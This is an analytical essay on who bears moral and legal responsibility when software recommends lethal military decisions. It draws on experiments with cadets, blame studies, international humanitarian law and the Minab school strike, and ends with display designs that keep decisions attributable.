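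The number of options cannot fully explain these results. Every group had two options when free and one under orders, but only civilians and senior cadets responded to the difference. The leader in version 3 fired because an order forbade holding fire without consent. If that leader had spent years carrying out orders, the decision might have felt much like any other.

It would be absurd to judge who is responsible by who feels responsible, because an army could then make its soldiers less responsible for their actions just by training them to obey.

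### When a machine makes the recommendation

Researchers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy and their colleagues have run similar experiments in which software replaces the person giving orders. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével et al., 2023), 31 cadets acted as drone operators. Each trial showed a grid with 100 groups of ten allied soldiers and, in two-thirds of trials, one enemy. If the cadet left the enemy alone, five allied soldiers would die. An attack could kill nearby allies, with a probability that depended on their distance.

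In a difficult trial, for example, 30 allies might each face a 20 per cent risk of being killed if the cadet attacked. Attacking would kill six of them on average, so holding fire was slightly better. With 20 allies at a 10 per cent risk, attacking would kill two on average and was the better choice. The cadets completed one block with a basic display, one with an added scale showing the risk to allies, and one in which software recommended attacking or holding fire, whichever had the lower expected losses. After each block, cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100.

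| Help from the software | Felt responsibility | Choices with the lowest expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| Basic display | 84 | 94.1 per cent |
| Display and risk scale | 72 | 92.6 per cent |
| Display and recommendation | 59 | 95.8 per cent |

The level of help had a large effect on these ratings, accounting for 36 per cent of the variation left after setting aside stable differences between cadets. Even the risk scale, which left the choice entirely open, lowered the ratings.

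The cadets felt much less responsible, although their decisions hardly changed. The recommendation had no significant effect on how often they attacked. It improved their choices compared with the risk scale, but only slightly compared with the basic display. Their estimates of the interval between the key press and a tone didn't change significantly with the level of help, although an earlier flight-simulator experiment had found less binding as automation increased. Salatino and colleagues suggest that the two methods measure different things. Asking people directly about responsibility prompts them to consider who else contributed, which asking them to estimate an interval does not.

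In a second experiment (*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers decided whether to attack when civilians, allies or infrastructure might be at risk. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without a recommendation. This time they rated their responsibility after seeing the result of each decision.

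Average ratings fell from 75 without AI to 69 with it, and from 73 with 15 seconds to 71 with four. The AI accounted for 25 per cent of the remaining variation and the time limit for 18 per cent. These percentages are high because the shifts were consistent across people, but the shifts themselves were small, at six and two points on a 200-point scale. The fall was also much smaller than in the first experiment, possibly because people who rate each decision separately think about what they did, while people who rate a whole block think about how much help they had.

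The researchers cite another of their experiments, a 2025 study in *Scientific Reports* on how an AI's behaviour influences moral decisions, as further evidence that people feel less responsible when they work with AI. Together, the findings make a modest effect fairly credible, though they come from one research group and small samples of Belgian military personnel.

Feeling less responsible can be reasonable. If a system supplied part of the reasoning, the person contributed less, and the students in the ResQu experiment felt they contributed less when they worked with a strong system. But contributing less does not reduce the duty to check. A cadet who approves an attack after a recommendation has the same role responsibility as one who approves it without help.

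### The moral buffer

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in the 2000s that a weapon's interface can act as a "moral buffer". Operators who see symbols on a screen, far from the people they may kill, can distance themselves from what they are doing. Automation adds to this distance if they come to see the system as an authority and feel that it made the decision. Designers may unintentionally strengthen the effect by making the screen clean and pleasant so that it is easier to use. In the base-defence case, the word "unacceptable" beside "warn" and "hold" could make approving the shot feel like agreeing with a verdict instead of choosing to kill someone.

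The Belgian experiments support this argument's claim about feelings, since people felt less responsible when software advised them. They give little support to its claim about behaviour, because the cadets didn't attack significantly more often with a recommendation. The experiments also didn't vary distance or the look of the screen, so they test only the part of the argument that concerns automation.

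Decisions about money provide better evidence that people behave worse. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants could involve an AI when deciding how much money to transfer to another person. Those who did so transferred significantly less. People who generally cared more about others were more likely to involve the AI, perhaps because they had more guilt to avoid. It is therefore unlikely that transfers were lower because selfish people were more willing to use it. People who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to use it.

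In a broader review, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) describe how people can use machines to disguise or carry out morally questionable behaviour towards others. In *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the researcher Nils Köbis recommends interfaces that make it harder for people to hide behind the machine and easier for them to think about the consequences of their instructions.

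Keeping a little more money is very different from killing someone, and most operators are not looking for an excuse to fire. The moral buffer matters most in version 4, where a leader who felt more responsible might have spent more than two seconds on the decision. In version 2, even a leader who felt fully responsible could not have seen the flight plan.

### Whom observers blame

In his argument about autonomous weapons, Robert Sparrow assumes that people would find it strange to hold a machine morally responsible. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants read about a General Smith, who sends an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. The pilot was an experienced human in about half of the stories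 and an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions" in the rest. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general from 1 to 7.

The table gives the differences between the two stories in standard deviations.

| Country | Participants | Human pilot more responsible than AI pilot by | General more responsible with AI pilot by |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
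| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

Participants considered the bombing about equally wrong in the story with a human pilot and the one with an AI. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, but still gave it an average rating above the midpoint of the scale. They held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending a human pilot, though still less responsible than the human pilot who did the bombing. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings for pilot and general, the result was nearly the same for the human team and the mixed one. When an AI replaced the human pilot, people seem to have divided the blame between the general and the machine rather than leaving some of it unassigned.

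This finding describes what people think, and most philosophers would say that those who blamed the AI were wrong. Kneer and Christen asked separately about causal responsibility to discourage participants from confusing it with moral responsibility, but some may have done so anyway. Others may have imagined that the AI had malicious intentions. The story also involves a fully autonomous weapon and an obvious war crime, whereas the leader in the base-defence case approves the shot and makes a mistake.

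The words used to describe an AI can also affect who gets the blame. Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026), in *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, summarise an experiment by Petersen and Almor that compared sentences such as "Dr. AI advised" with "The AI system was used to advise". The wording changed how people assigned responsibility for harm, especially if they had little experience of such systems. Lo Bue and colleagues warn that describing AI as an agent may shift perceived responsibility away from developers and organisations, and towards users and the AI systems. A reporter's choice of words doesn't change who was actually responsible, so a poll about the pilot's death would be poor evidence of who was at fault.

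### When refusing brings more blame

Like the team leader, doctors may have to accept or reject a machine's advice and answer for the result. *Diffused responsibility*, a discussion of clinical decision support, describes a hypothetical doctor who fundamentally disagrees with a system's recommendation but follows it because the system has always been right before, and the patient is harmed. A doctor might follow such advice because they believe the system knows better, or because they fear what will happen to them if they reject it and turn out to be wrong.

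Experiments with mock jurors suggest that this fear can be reasonable. In a 2021 study by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, US adults read about a doctor whose treatment harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants blamed the doctor less for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Doctors who rejected advice to give unusual treatment and provided standard care instead did not receive a similar reduction in blame.

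Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Jurors were more likely to side against the radiologist if an AI had detected the abnormality than if the AI had also missed it. The image and the radiologist's mistake were the same in both cases. Jurors may have thought that the AI's warning gave the radiologist a reason to look again, which is fair. But if an AI flags many healthy patients, radiologists have to reject most of its warnings, and a juror who hears about only one warning may not realise this.

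Expected blame can rule out an option even when that option would do less harm. Suppose that letting an attack through and shooting down a harmless aircraft would do equal harm. A leader who wants to minimise harm should fire only if the chance of an attack is above 50 per cent. Now suppose the leader expects four times as much blame for wrongly rejecting a recommendation to fire as for wrongly following it. A leader who wants to minimise blame will fire whenever the chance is above 20 per cent, because at 20 per cent the expected blame is the same for both choices (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). At 30 per cent, this leader would fire even though holding fire would do less harm on average.

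This is version 3 without the written order. The display may present "hold" as a free choice, and the rules may permit it, but the leader can still regard it as unacceptable because of what happened to the last person who rejected a recommendation. An investigator who reads only the orders and the display would miss this. Even a false rumour that a colleague lost a promotion after overruling the system could have the same effect as a rule.

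Leaders might instead reject the machine's good recommendations if they expected severe blame whenever they approved a mistaken one. The four-to-one ratio is invented, and the medical results come from civilians judging doctors, so we can't use either to estimate how much blame a military leader would expect.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. In her comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot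 disconnected. Public discussion focused on the pilots' errors, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

The Uber crash of 2018 partly fits the description. Prosecutors charged the backup driver but not the company, although the software's warning came too late for even an attentive driver. The driver had been looking away from the road, but an operator who is at fault can still receive more than a fair share of the blame.

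Experiments support parts of Elish's idea. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues reported that when a human driver and an automated system share control of a car and both make mistakes, people blame the machine less than the human. In the few interviews at the Israeli cheese factory, most of the employees also blamed the operator for obeying a false alert.

Other results show blame moving away from people. Kneer and Christen's participants gave the AI pilot a substantial share of the blame, and the general received less than a human pilot would have. Kneer and Christen also cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which superiors escaped punishment more easily when they delegated a task to a machine than to a person. Using a machine can therefore reduce blame for the people who decided to use it, while the operator beside it can still be blamed. Kneer and Christen's story doesn't test whether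 this happens within one team, because it has no one between the general and the AI.

Experiments of this kind may also miss an important cause of moral crumple zones. Participants usually learn what the machine did, what the person did and who gave the orders. After a real accident, the operator's action often becomes public first, while the manufacturer and the operator's organisation hold much of the other evidence. In version 2, a news report could accurately state that the leader had approved the shot and that the dead pilot was a civilian. Readers could blame the leader without any bias in favour of machines, because they would not know about the filter.

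## Who answers for the decision in law and in the chain of command?

Lawyers and military investigators, unlike the public, have to apply rules about whose conduct counts and how much fault they must prove. Most of these rules are part of international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, which limits how armed forces may fight.

Breaking humanitarian law is not always a crime. For example, a camp commander who confiscates a prisoner of war's guitar breaks the rule that prisoners may have musical instruments, but does not commit a war crime (Rona, 2026, *The Iranian School Strike*). A state can therefore owe compensation for an attack even if no court could convict anyone for it, and an armed force can discipline its members for carelessness that falls well short of a crime.

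### Which treaties bind which states

| Treaty | Position of the United States, Israel and Iran |
|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions (1949) | All three are parties, like every other state |
| Additional Protocol I to those conventions (1977) | None is a party, but its main targeting rules bind them as custom |
| Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (1998) | None is a party |

Customary rules bind even states that have not signed the treaty containing them, because states in general follow those rules and accept them as law. Bill Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, thinks the Protocol's main targeting rules bind all three countries in this way (Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*). According to Rona, the United States does not dispute that the duty to take precautions binds it as custom. More than 170 states, including Britain and Australia, have joined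 the Protocol and must follow its text.

The International Criminal Court can normally try people only for crimes committed on a member state's territory or by a member state's nationals. Anna Marie Brennan of the University of Waikato points out that it therefore has no automatic jurisdiction over the Iran war. The Rome Statute is still useful for judging such cases because it influences how most US allies understand war crimes.

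### The duty to verify a target

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, anyone who plans an attack or decides on one must make every feasible check that the target is not civilian. They must also take all feasible precautions when they choose weapons and methods. "Attack" includes defensive fire, so the rule covers the leader's shot at the aircraft. A separate paragraph on operations at sea and in the air requires "all reasonable precautions", which may be a slightly lower standard.

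Orenstein (2026) explains in *When Intelligence Fails* that what is feasible depends on the conditions and on the time and resources available. A team with 20 seconds cannot send another aircraft to look, but it can read a flight plan on its own display. Planners with weeks to prepare a strike on a building can do much more.

Investigators must judge a decision on the information available at the time, which protects the leader in version 1, where all the evidence pointed to an attack. But Boothby emphasises that attackers must obtain as much relevant information as possible beforehand. An investigator should therefore establish what the leader knew and could reasonably have found out. A recording of a display with only one acceptable option is good evidence of what the leader knew, but little evidence of what other information was available.

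When attackers doubt whether a normally civilian object, such as a school, has a military use, Article 52 requires them to presume that it does not. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual has described a similar duty since its 2023 update. This presumption is hard to apply when a display shows only the label "hostile" and not the estimate behind it. The law sets no percentage, so whoever chooses the threshold for that label in effect decides how much doubt the leader is shown.

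The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that humans must make legal determinations, such as whether a target is lawful or whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. It accepts that software can help people consider all the available information, but says that responsibility for these judgments cannot pass to a machine. The ICRC considers relying solely on one system's output unlikely to meet the legal duty, and says people must have the ability and time to understand and challenge that output.

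This standard would be hard to meet for the leader in version 2, who had one display and 20 seconds. Refusing to fire could also have led to deaths. The ICRC addresses its recommendations to the people who design systems and decide how forces use them, and in version 2 those people had far more time than the leader to arrange a second source of information.

### The leader who approves

The Rome Statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. Its general rule requires intent and knowledge, and Orenstein concludes that even gross negligence would not be enough. A leader who honestly believes an aircraft is attacking does not intend to attack a civilian, even if a more careful leader would have discovered the mistake.

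A system that presents only one acceptable option makes such a mistake easier to believe, so it can help protect the leader from conviction. The leader must still explain the approval to superiors.

Military discipline requires less fault. Under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which governs members of the US armed forces, neglect can be enough for dereliction of duty. But Kumar (2026) explains in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that the code contains no specific war crimes, so prosecutors normally have to use ordinary offences. Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer whom Kumar cites, thinks murder and involuntary manslaughter fit targeting decisions badly.

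In practice, punishment is rare. After the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and imposed minor disciplinary measures. It concluded that the attack was not a war crime, because that label was typically reserved for intentional acts.

### Can a careless mistake be a war crime?

The missile strike on the school at Minab has made this question urgent. Military records reportedly still labelled the school as part of a naval base. Several lawyers who analysed the strike concluded that it probably broke humanitarian law if the reports are accurate, but they disagree about which rules.

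Boothby thinks the attack appears to have breached the ban on attacking civilians and civilian objects. Rona doubts this if the attackers honestly believed the building belonged to the base, but thinks they almost certainly breached the duty to take precautions. Orenstein thinks the attack on its face breached the ban, because a target must in fact be military, but notes that the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that it is. He treats a failure to verify the building's current use as a separate violation.

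The case that the attacker failed to take precautions is strong. The building was a fixed target and had been a school for about a decade. Rona argues a visual inspection would have shown a fence, a playground and bright murals. The strike took place on the first day of the war, after a long military build-up that gave planners time to check. Boothby also thinks Iran broke its own duty by putting a school so close to a base, but such a breach would not release the attacker from the duty to verify the target.

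Whether the failure was a *crime* is much more contentious. Rona, who worked on the definitions of crimes for the Rome Statute, says its drafters deliberately left out failures to take precautions because the standard seemed too vague for criminal law. Orenstein thinks relying on an outdated record falls well short of intent if nobody in the targeting process knew that the building was a school.

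Kumar argues that recklessness, meaning consciously taking an unjustified risk, can be enough for a war crime. The ICRC's study of customary law defines war crimes as acts committed intentionally or recklessly. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. In April 2026 more than 100 US-based experts in international law said that the Minab strike could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. The US military generally reads "wilfully" more narrowly, as intentional or deliberate.

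Even if recklessness is enough, a prosecutor would have to find someone who was aware of the risk. Kumar cites the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese's example of a person who shells a town despite a high and unjustified risk of killing civilians. That person presumably knows that civilians live there. At Minab, the people who approved the strike may not have known that anyone had reason to doubt the record.

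The alerts about old intelligence that officials reportedly ignored could therefore be decisive. If a commander saw an alert about this particular building and went ahead to save time, the case that the commander was reckless would be strong. It would be weaker if the system attached the same alert to thousands of records, or if the alert reached only junior analysts.

Going further than most commentators, the UN fact-finding mission on Iran found in September 2026 reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, which it attributed to a reckless failure to verify the target. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the United States had not answered the mission's requests for information. The finding is not legally binding, and the White House and State Department rejected it, according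 to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

Some lawyers highly critical of the war also doubted the mission's reasoning. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) criticised that reasoning, though its author had no doubt that the United States, Israel and Iran had all committed war crimes in the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

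The word "indiscriminate" is one difficulty, because lawyers usually apply it to attackers who are indifferent to what they hit, and the mission also found that the school was the intended point of impact. Aiming precisely at a building that nobody has checked might count as indifference, but that stretches the usual meaning. Additional Protocol I treats an indiscriminate attack as a grave breach, its most serious category of violation, only if the attacker knows that it will cause excessive civilian harm. People who mistook the school for a naval building would not have known this.

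US criminal law is also disputed. The War Crimes Act covers violations of certain articles of the 1907 Hague rules, including Article 27, which requires attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings used for religion, art, science or charity. Rona argues that this can include a school, so failing to take adequate precautions is a crime under US law. The argument is clever but not very strong, because Article 56 of the same rules, on property in occupied territory, explicitly mentions education. This suggests that the drafters would have named it in Article 27 if they had meant to include it. Orenstein considers the parts of the Act on murder and the intentional infliction of serious injury, which do not fit an honest mistake.

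In *"Mistakes" in War* (2024), Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan propose legal responsibility for recklessness, among other reforms. This would at least remove the present uncertainty, although courts would still need evidence of what particular people knew. Trumbull argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) that this body of law is poorly suited to giving the public the clarity it wants immediately after an attack kills civilians.

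Rona sees no prospect of an American prosecution under the present administration. But the War Crimes Act allows the death penalty for crimes that cause death, so no time limit applies and a later administration could prosecute. Some other countries could also try suspects who travelled there, if their laws cover the alleged crime.

### The commander

A commander who plans or authorises an attack has the same duty to verify as anyone else who decides on it, but usually has more ways to fulfil it. The leader in version 2 could not redesign the display, but a senior commander could have ordered tests of the filter or a second source of information. Kumar cites commentators who argue that the duty to obtain information can therefore extend to the highest levels of command.

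Commanders can also be criminally responsible for what their subordinates do. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must show that forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime because the commander failed to control them properly. The commander must also have known about the crime, or had reason to know, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, stop it or report it.

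Orenstein describes the required mental state as knowledge or conscious disregard of information. In the Statute, conscious disregard is the test for civilian superiors, such as ministers, while for military commanders it is enough that they "should have known" in the circumstances. This lower standard might seem to cover a general who ignored repeated reports that a display was incomplete.

Command responsibility depends on a subordinate's crime, and software cannot commit one. If an incomplete display leads an honest team leader to kill a civilian, the leader has probably committed no crime for which the commander could share responsibility. The more convincingly a system presents a mistaken option, the harder it becomes to convict the commander under this doctrine. A prosecutor would instead have to show that the commander personally committed a crime, for example by ordering attacks knowing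 they would hit civilians.

Rona nevertheless thinks that people who set policies are more exposed than those who carry out attacks. He mentions Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's dismissal of "stupid" rules of engagement, and says such statements could matter if someone showed that they led to rule changes that caused the strike. Kumar points to the dismantling of most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, but investigators would need to show that a team, if it had still existed, would have checked this target.

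### The people who set the thresholds and supply the data

Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. Boothby takes this to cover everyone involved in an attack. Orenstein similarly thinks targeting officers, military lawyers and the approving commander share the duty to verify, even when an intelligence agency supplied the original label.

US targeting doctrine has six phases, from setting objectives to assessing the damage. Orenstein believes the process at Minab probably failed in the second, target development, when officers must confirm that a proposed target is lawful. Doctrine requires them to use current data from all sources rather than rely on an old label. Military lawyers also review targets, but a lawyer who reads the same outdated label will reach the same wrong conclusion. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural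 Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify such failures even when it did not create the faulty intelligence.

It is less clear whether Article 57's stricter duty to verify covers someone who set a threshold or filter months earlier. That person had no particular aircraft in mind and may not have "planned" an attack in the usual sense. A criminal case would be even harder to make, because liability for helping with a war crime normally requires at least knowing that one is helping, and the Rome Statute generally requires the *purpose* of making the crime easier. An engineer who removed flight plans to tidy a screen had neither that knowledge nor that purpose.

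Superiors could still discipline members of the armed force who set the filter carelessly, and an employer could dismiss a civilian engineer who did the same. These consequences are modest for people whose choice may have left the leader with only one acceptable option. Criminal law concentrates on people who know about a particular attack, but the people with the most influence over the options may have finished their work long before it.

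### The manufacturer

Someone injured by a defect in an ordinary product can often sue its maker, and in many countries does not have to prove that the maker was careless. A filter that hides civilian flight plans from a weapon's operator might well count as a defect, but United States law gives military products special protection.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court gave contractors a defence against claims about the design of military equipment. It applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that the contractor knew of and the government did not. If the armed force in version 2 had asked for the filter and knew its effects, the company would probably be protected. A company that knew the filter hid civilian flights but didn't tell the government could lose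 this defence.

Relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655, which the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims against both in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). US law preserves the government's immunity for wartime combat, and the court held that the companies could not be sued for such an attack either. A foreign pilot's family in version 2 would face the same obstacle if an American force had fired the weapon.

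The European Union's AI Act leaves a similar gap because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. An armed force can still demand repairs, withhold payment or stop buying from the company, but only if it wants to expose the fault. Rona points out that private firms normally face pressure from regulators, courts and consumers, while few such pressures apply to military systems. He worries that this encourages systems that are biased towards labelling things as targets.

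### The state

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do. Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions requires it to respect those conventions and ensure that others respect them. If its forces break humanitarian law, it must make full reparation, which can include compensation and rehabilitation. Nobody has to identify a guilty individual first, so a state can be responsible for the combined effect of small failures even when no one person did enough wrong to deserve punishment.

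But state responsibility requires a breach. If the law forbids only attacks that are unreasonable on the information available, a reasonable mistake breaks no rule and creates no duty to compensate. If a target must in fact be military, as Orenstein's stricter reading suggests, the state can be responsible even if everyone acted carefully. The choice between these readings matters most in version 1.

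Enforcement is another problem, because the International Court of Justice can order reparation only when it has jurisdiction over the dispute. In 1989, Iran took the United States to the court over Flight 655. They settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. The families received money although the Navy had found no negligence and an American court had rejected claims against the government. Kumar warns that such payments do not necessarily amount to proper reparation, because they involve no admission of wrongdoing.

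Boothby also derives a duty to investigate from Common Article 1. He says an inquiry must be thorough, independent, impartial and effective, and the state should publish its findings as far as security allows. For a strike like Minab, he thinks investigators should establish which sources planners did not consider and whether any doubts reached the people who made the decision. These questions are especially important when a system presents a single option, because an inquiry that examined only the final approval would miss both. *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examines American accountability for the strike.

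### Do rules on human judgment cover recommendations?

The rules described so far apply whatever technology an attacker uses. Governments have also written policies specifically for autonomous weapons, but these only partly cover recommendation systems.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if its software identifies, cues or prioritises targets but an operator decides which ones to engage. The directive therefore covers the recommendation software in the base-defence case if that software is part of the weapon system, but it appears not to cover a separate platform such as Maven.

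The directive also requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. But it is internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it, and breaking it does not by itself give a victim's family a right to sue.

Oliverio reported that witnesses warned Congress on 16 September 2026 about relying on human approval. The warning applies to recommendation systems as much as to weapons, because a person can approve a target list without being able to check it. But testimony creates no legal duty, so Congress would have to pass a law to make the warning binding.

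On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

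Recommendation systems will probably fall outside the new rules unless negotiators deliberately include them. Earlier drafts by the UN expert group described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. None of the four versions of the base-defence system can fire without the leader's approval, so a definition like this would exclude them all. A state might also avoid the rules by adding an approval button to a weapon that would otherwise fire by itself.

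### The law applied to the four versions

The table assumes that the base belongs to a state bound by the customary targeting rules.

| Version | The leader | The people behind the system or order | The state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Facts | No crime, and probably no breach | No apparent fault | Responsible only on the stricter reading |
| 2. Hidden evidence | Honest mistake, so no crime | Possible failure of precautions, and discipline if careless | Probably responsible if showing the plan was feasible |
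| 3. Cost of refusing | Possible crime if the leader believed the plan | Possible failure of precautions by the order's author | Probably responsible |
| 4. Failure to look | Failure to verify, with discipline likely and a crime only if recklessness is enough | Possible fault if training encouraged quick approval | Probably responsible |

The leader in version 4 had 18 seconds left to read the flight plan, so verification was clearly feasible. The leader was reckless if they knew that the display often showed civilian flight plans and chose not to look, because they then consciously took a risk. If they approved out of habit, without thinking, they were negligent, which is enough for discipline but not for a war crime.

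The leader might meet the strict test of intent and knowledge only in Version 3. If the leader distrusted the plan and thought the aircraft was attacking, they made a mistake, but if they believed the plan and fired anyway, they intentionally attacked someone they believed to be a civilian. Obeying orders would be a doubtful defence. Rona says it fails if the subordinate knew the order was unlawful or if the order was manifestly unlawful. An order to get consent before holding fire is not obviously criminal as a general rule, but the leader could see what it meant for this pilot.

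The order itself is also questionable, because it required permission *not* to fire, while humanitarian law requires attackers to verify a target before they fire. Whoever wrote it should have considered what a team would do if it had evidence that an aircraft was civilian but could not reach a superior.

In version 2, the result depends on whose information counts. The armed force had the flight plan in its system, but the leader did not have it. A court judging the leader should therefore disregard the plan, while a court judging the state could reasonably treat it as available information that the state's own filter had kept from the leader, who needed it.

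## How can a team keep its decisions attributable, and how is one attributed afterwards?

Unless someone recorded what reached the system and what appeared on the screen, a court cannot separate what the armed force knew in version 2 from what the leader knew. So a team that wants to know afterwards whose decision it was has to prepare in advance. Much of this preparation also helps people decide better at the time. But each measure works against only some of the ways options disappear, and each takes time, requires staff or reduces accuracy.

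### Evidence the operator cannot see

The most direct remedy for version 2 is information that does not pass through the same sensors, filters and databases as the recommendation. With a telephone line to civilian air traffic control, someone at the base could have learned of the flight plan regardless of what the filter did.

The strike on the school at Minab shows that such information must also reach commanders. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the database the US military uses to develop targets, so commanders never received the note.

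Consulting a second source takes time and can let more attackers through. Two sources with unrelated errors will rarely both mistake the same harmless aircraft for an attacker. But if each also misses 10 of every 100 attackers, a team that fires only when both report an attack will let through 19 in 100 instead of 10 (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19). A team defending a base might reject that trade. Planners of a strike on a fixed building have much less reason to reject it, because they can usually wait and look again.

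Designers can also make the system show why it discarded an option. In the running case, the screen marks "hold" unacceptable without explanation. If it added "no evidence that the aircraft is civilian; flight plans not searched", the leader of version 2 would at least know what was missing. The software can display this only if its designers made it record what it leaves out.

The evidence for such explanations is mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people relied on a system more sensibly when they could see how confident it was, but still tended to follow it when it was wrong. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people relied less on AI when checking its answer took less effort than solving the problem themselves. An explanation is therefore more likely to help if an operator can check it at a glance.

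Giving people more options can make their decisions worse. In *Give Me a Choice* (2024), people who could select only one action decided more accurately than those who could select two, four or six. This is a good reason not to give a leader with 20 seconds a long list of options. But the result depends on the remaining action being good, and in version 2 an investigator would doubt that it was.

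A display can also show the age and origin of its data, which helps when an old record has ruled out an option. The imagery used for Minab was reportedly seven years old, although people had reviewed the building several times without updating the database. A label with only the date of the last review could have made the record look current. The label would be more useful if it showed when the image was taken and when someone last confirmed what the building was for.

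Targeting platforms can already flag old data and prompt further checks, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*. Where the data came from also matters, because a polished summary can hide a weak source. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source. The false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship had led US forces to prepare to board the vessel, and military planes were already in the air when someone found the mistake.

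These are individual cases, so they show that the information was missing but not how often people would have acted on it. Warnings also lose their effect when there are too many. Devitt (2022), who studies responsibility in human-machine military teams, notes that Uber turned down the safety settings of its self-driving test cars because frequent alerts distracted the drivers, who had stopped believing them. A targeting system that put the same warning on thousands of old records would probably have the same problem.

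### Making sure that someone looks

In version 4, the evidence was on the screen, but the leader did not read it. One remedy is to make the operator record a judgment before the recommendation appears.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with 150 people in Spain. Participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged how likely it was that the defendant was guilty. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. One group gave a verdict before seeing the AI's assessment, while the other confirmed or changed the assessment before giving a verdict.

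| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own verdict correct when the AI was wrong | 66.2 per cent | 36.8 per cent |
| Correct when confirming or changing the wrong assessment | 43.2 per cent | 34.2 per cent |
| Own verdict correct in both cases where the AI was right | 35.1 per cent | 63.2 per cent |

The first row shows a large advantage for judging first, but most of it disappeared once people saw the wrong assessment. The remaining difference, in the second row, was not statistically significant. People in the drone simulations also judged first and often reversed themselves. The last row shows what people lose by judging without help when the system is right, although those who judged first could still use the AI's assessment afterwards.

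An early judgment therefore helps the investigator more than it improves the decision. An approval on its own doesn't show whether the recommendation changed the leader's mind. It probably did if the leader entered "unsure" and approved the shot after seeing "engage". If the leader had already entered "hostile", the approval looks like independent agreement.

Recording how sure the person was also helps. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people whose first answer differed from the AI's adopted the AI's answer 82 per cent of the time when they were least confident and 36 per cent when they were most confident. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of only 27 participants. The main drawback of these entries is the time they take. A three-second entry would use 15 per cent of the 20 seconds available to the leader.

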